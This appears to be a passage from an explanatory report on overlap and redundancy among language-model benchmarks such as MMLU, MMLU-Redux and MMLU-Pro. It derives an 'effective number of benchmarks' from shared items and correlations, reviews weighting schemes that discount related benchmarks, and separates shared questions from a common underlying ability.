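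Some deletions are mistakes. Gupta and colleagues call a question leaked if all seven models they used can pick the right answer with high confidence when they see only the options. Models could also do this if the wrong options are silly, which is a flaw in the question but not a leak. Embedding searches with a loose threshold also cause many mistaken deletions, as Xin found with mathematics problems. Losing a few good training items rarely matters, but a test may have only a few hundred items, so it makes sense to use a loose threshold for training data and to check every proposed deletion from a test by hand.

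Gupta and colleagues kept half of each cluster of similar questions to preserve the mix of topics, and a random tenth of the easy questions in case future models fail them. However, they removed one whole subject, moral scenarios, because it was so different from the rest.

### How much two related scores count for

Suppose one test has n₁ items, another has n₂, and m items are in both. For a given model, treat the result on each item as a random draw with variance σ², unrelated to the results on other items. The correlation between the two scores follows in three steps:

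- The scores are averages, so their variances are σ²/n₁ and σ²/n₂.
- Only the shared items contribute to the covariance, which is mσ²/(n₁n₂).
- Dividing the covariance by the product of the standard deviations, σ²/√(n₁n₂), gives ρ = m/√(n₁n₂).

For benchmarks A and B, ρ = 200/√(500 × 500) = 0.4.

Now take the average of k scores that all have variance v, with the same correlation ρ between every pair. The variance of their sum is kv + k(k − 1)ρv, and dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

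v(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k

An average of k′ independent scores would have variance v/k′. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of benchmarks:

k′ = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

A and B therefore count as 2/1.4 ≈ 1.43 benchmarks. The count never exceeds 1/ρ, however many benchmarks are added, so a hundred benchmarks with a correlation of 0.4 would count as fewer than 2.5.

It is better to remove the duplicates before averaging, because the simple average counts 200 questions twice, which makes it less precise. A and B contain 800 different questions, as many as 1.6 benchmarks of 500. For a model with 50% accuracy, the standard error is 2.24 percentage points on A alone, 1.87 for the average of A and B, and 1.77 for the 800 questions together.

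The formula assumes that the model gets the same result on a shared item both times, which won't always be true because B's versions are reworded. If results on the original and reworded items correlate at 0.8, ρ falls from 0.4 to 0.32 and the effective number rises to about 1.5. The formula also assumes that all items have the same variance, which won't be true if some are much easier than others.

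More seriously, the formula leaves out dependence from a shared style or source. A and the other 500 questions in S have no items in common, so the formula gives ρ = 0 and counts them as two benchmarks. But a model may be unusually good or bad at S's kind of question. If this adds the same error, with a standard deviation of 2 points, to both scores, the shared variance is 4 and the variance of each score is 5 + 4 = 9. The correlation is then 4/9 ≈ 0.44, and the two results count as about 1.4 benchmarks.

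### MMLU, MMLU-Redux and MMLU-Pro in one suite

*Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026), a one-person report on two small language models, averages scores on 50 benchmarks to compare models before post-training. Five of the 50 belong to the MMLU family. The suite includes MMLU in two question formats, MMLU-Redux twice, and MMLU-Pro once.

At most 7,771 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions come from MMLU, assuming Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) started with MMLU's 14,042 test questions. In *MMLU-Pro*, they removed 5,886 MMLU questions that most of eight older models answered correctly. That would leave 8,156, and expert reviewers found 385 of those unsuitable. MMLU-Pro's other questions, at least 4,261, come from a science website and two smaller benchmarks, TheoremQA and SciBench.

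The formula then gives these correlations, assuming the 3,000-question version of MMLU-Redux:

| Pair | Shared questions | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU and MMLU-Redux | 3,000 | 0.46 |
| MMLU and MMLU-Pro | up to 7,771 | up to 0.60 |
| MMLU-Redux and MMLU-Pro | up to about 1,660 | up to 0.28 |

The last row assumes that MMLU-Pro kept the same share of questions from MMLU-Redux as from MMLU. With the 5,399-question version, the first correlation would be 0.62.

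MMLU and MMLU-Pro together therefore count as at least 2/1.6 = 1.25 benchmarks. If the two listings of the same test have a correlation of 1, the average correlation over all ten pairs among the five entries is about 0.56, and the five count as roughly 1.5 benchmarks. If the other 45 benchmarks are unrelated, the five entries make up 10% of the overall average but, by this count, only about 3% of the independent evidence.

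These estimates are rough because two of the assumptions are false. MMLU-Pro gives most questions ten options, so a model may fail a question there that it got right in MMLU, which lowers the correlation. The questions that Wang and colleagues removed were easy, and a strong model gets nearly all of them right, so they add little to the variance of its MMLU score, which raises the correlation. If a model gets 95% of the removed questions and 60% of the others right, the correlation could be as high as 0.73.

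### Weights that discount related benchmarks

An index can keep all its benchmarks and give related ones less weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) develops weights that stop duplicated or nearly duplicated tasks from gaining influence. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, apply a similar idea to 148 benchmarks, using scores that developers had published for 354 versions of models. They compare short descriptions of the benchmarks and give each one this weight, before rescaling:

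weight of *i* = 1 / (sum of its similarities to all benchmarks, including itself)

Identical descriptions have a similarity of 1 and unrelated ones close to 0, so five copies of an otherwise unusual benchmark each get a weight of one fifth. The weights of the 148 benchmarks add up to about 104.

Lin and Lin tested the weights by adding four exact copies of a benchmark to the index and recalculating the ranking, and repeated this for eight benchmarks. With equal weights, models moved by 1.9 places on average and by at most 73. With the new weights, the average was 0.6 and the maximum 44. Weights based on knowledge of which entries were copies reduced these to 0.15 and 5, so a documented link is preferable to a guess from descriptions.

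When only a quarter of the models with a score on the original also had scores on the copies, the weights increased the average movement to 0.76 places, compared with 0.68 for equal weights. The original counted as a fifth of a vote for a model with no scores on the copies, while the original and copies together counted as a full vote for a model with scores on all of them. Calculating the weights separately for each model, from the benchmarks it has scores on, reduced the movement to 0.15.

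The total of 104 depends on a choice about how quickly similarity falls with distance, so it should not be taken as a count of independent benchmarks. For 14 benchmarks from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, the total is 12.5 under Lin and Lin's usual setting but ranges from 1.5 to 14.0 under other settings.

A related benchmark can still be useful even if it counts for less. In a simulation with fixed weights for eight abilities, Lin and Lin reduced the error of the overall score by 10% by adding four new measurements of one ability. Adding four exact copies of an existing measurement didn't change the error.

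### Shared items or one underlying ability?

Other researchers measure redundancy by checking whether benchmarks rank models in the same order. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) analysed six benchmark scores for each of 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2 and found that the six behave like about 1.7 independent scores. The closest pair was MMLU-Pro and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

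Sha and Zhao's 1.7 comes from a different measure than the effective number derived above. If all the scores had the same spread and the same correlation ρ, their measure would be k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ²), with ρ squared. For six scores, 1.7 implies ρ ≈ 0.71, and at that correlation the formula without the square would give 1.3.

The two calculations also use different kinds of correlation. The formula with m shared items describes the random error in one model's scores. Sha and Zhao's correlation describes differences between models, and it will be high whenever strong models do well on both tests. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) makes a similar distinction between overlap in the text of questions and overlap in how models perform.

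Two benchmarks' scores can be highly correlated across models even if the benchmarks share no questions. Suppose models differ in ability with a standard deviation of 15 points, and two 500-question tests both measure that ability with a random error of 2.24 points. Their scores have a correlation of 225/230 ≈ 0.978 if the tests share no questions, and 227/230 ≈ 0.987 if they share 200. So the correlation is nearly useless for detecting shared questions. A high correlation also doesn't make the second test redundant, because averaging two tests with no shared questions still halves the variance of the error.

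A single underlying ability is a more likely explanation than shared ancestry for the correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro scores. BBH comes from BIG-bench, an older collection that isn't among MMLU-Pro's documented sources. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) also supports this explanation. It measures how well 80 models compress scientific papers and code, without using any questions, and the results have a rank correlation of 0.88 with MMLU accuracy.

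For some groups of benchmarks, both explanations are plausible. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports high correlations among most of five mathematics benchmarks, including OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which both contain olympiad problems. It also finds that DROP and BBH, two reasoning benchmarks, rank models very similarly. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) starts with one benchmark and repeatedly adds the one least correlated with those already chosen. Once 12 of the 54 are chosen, every remaining benchmark has a correlation of at least 0.7 with one of them. We can't tell from these correlations alone whether the benchmarks share items.

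The correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. Across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about 0.5 between MATH and MuSR. In a subset of 188 well-known models, it was −0.64. The questions are the same in both cases, so shared items can't explain the difference.

Even a strongly correlated benchmark can affect a ranking. Removing MMLU-Pro from the leaderboard's average hardly changed Sha and Zhao's measure of redundancy, but it moved the leading model to fourth place and shifted 1,477 models by more than 100 places. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a more extreme example from cybersecurity, where a single factor explains 95% of the variation in scores, yet two benchmarks that both test vulnerability scoring rank the same ten models quite differently (a rank correlation of 0.29). This may be partly because the two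 benchmarks extract and score answers by different rules, though ten models is a small sample.

Redundancy isn't necessarily a defect either. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) tried to predict each of 12 benchmarks from the other 11 and found that some were far more predictable than others. The paper suggests that a predictable benchmark can still usefully represent its group. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which studies redundancy within benchmarks, notes that similar items can make a score less noisy.

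The best way to distinguish the two explanations is to delete the shared items from one benchmark and score the models again. If the two rankings still agree as closely as before, the agreement comes from something other than the shared items, most likely a common ability. This requires a list of the shared items and results for every item, which developers often don't publish.
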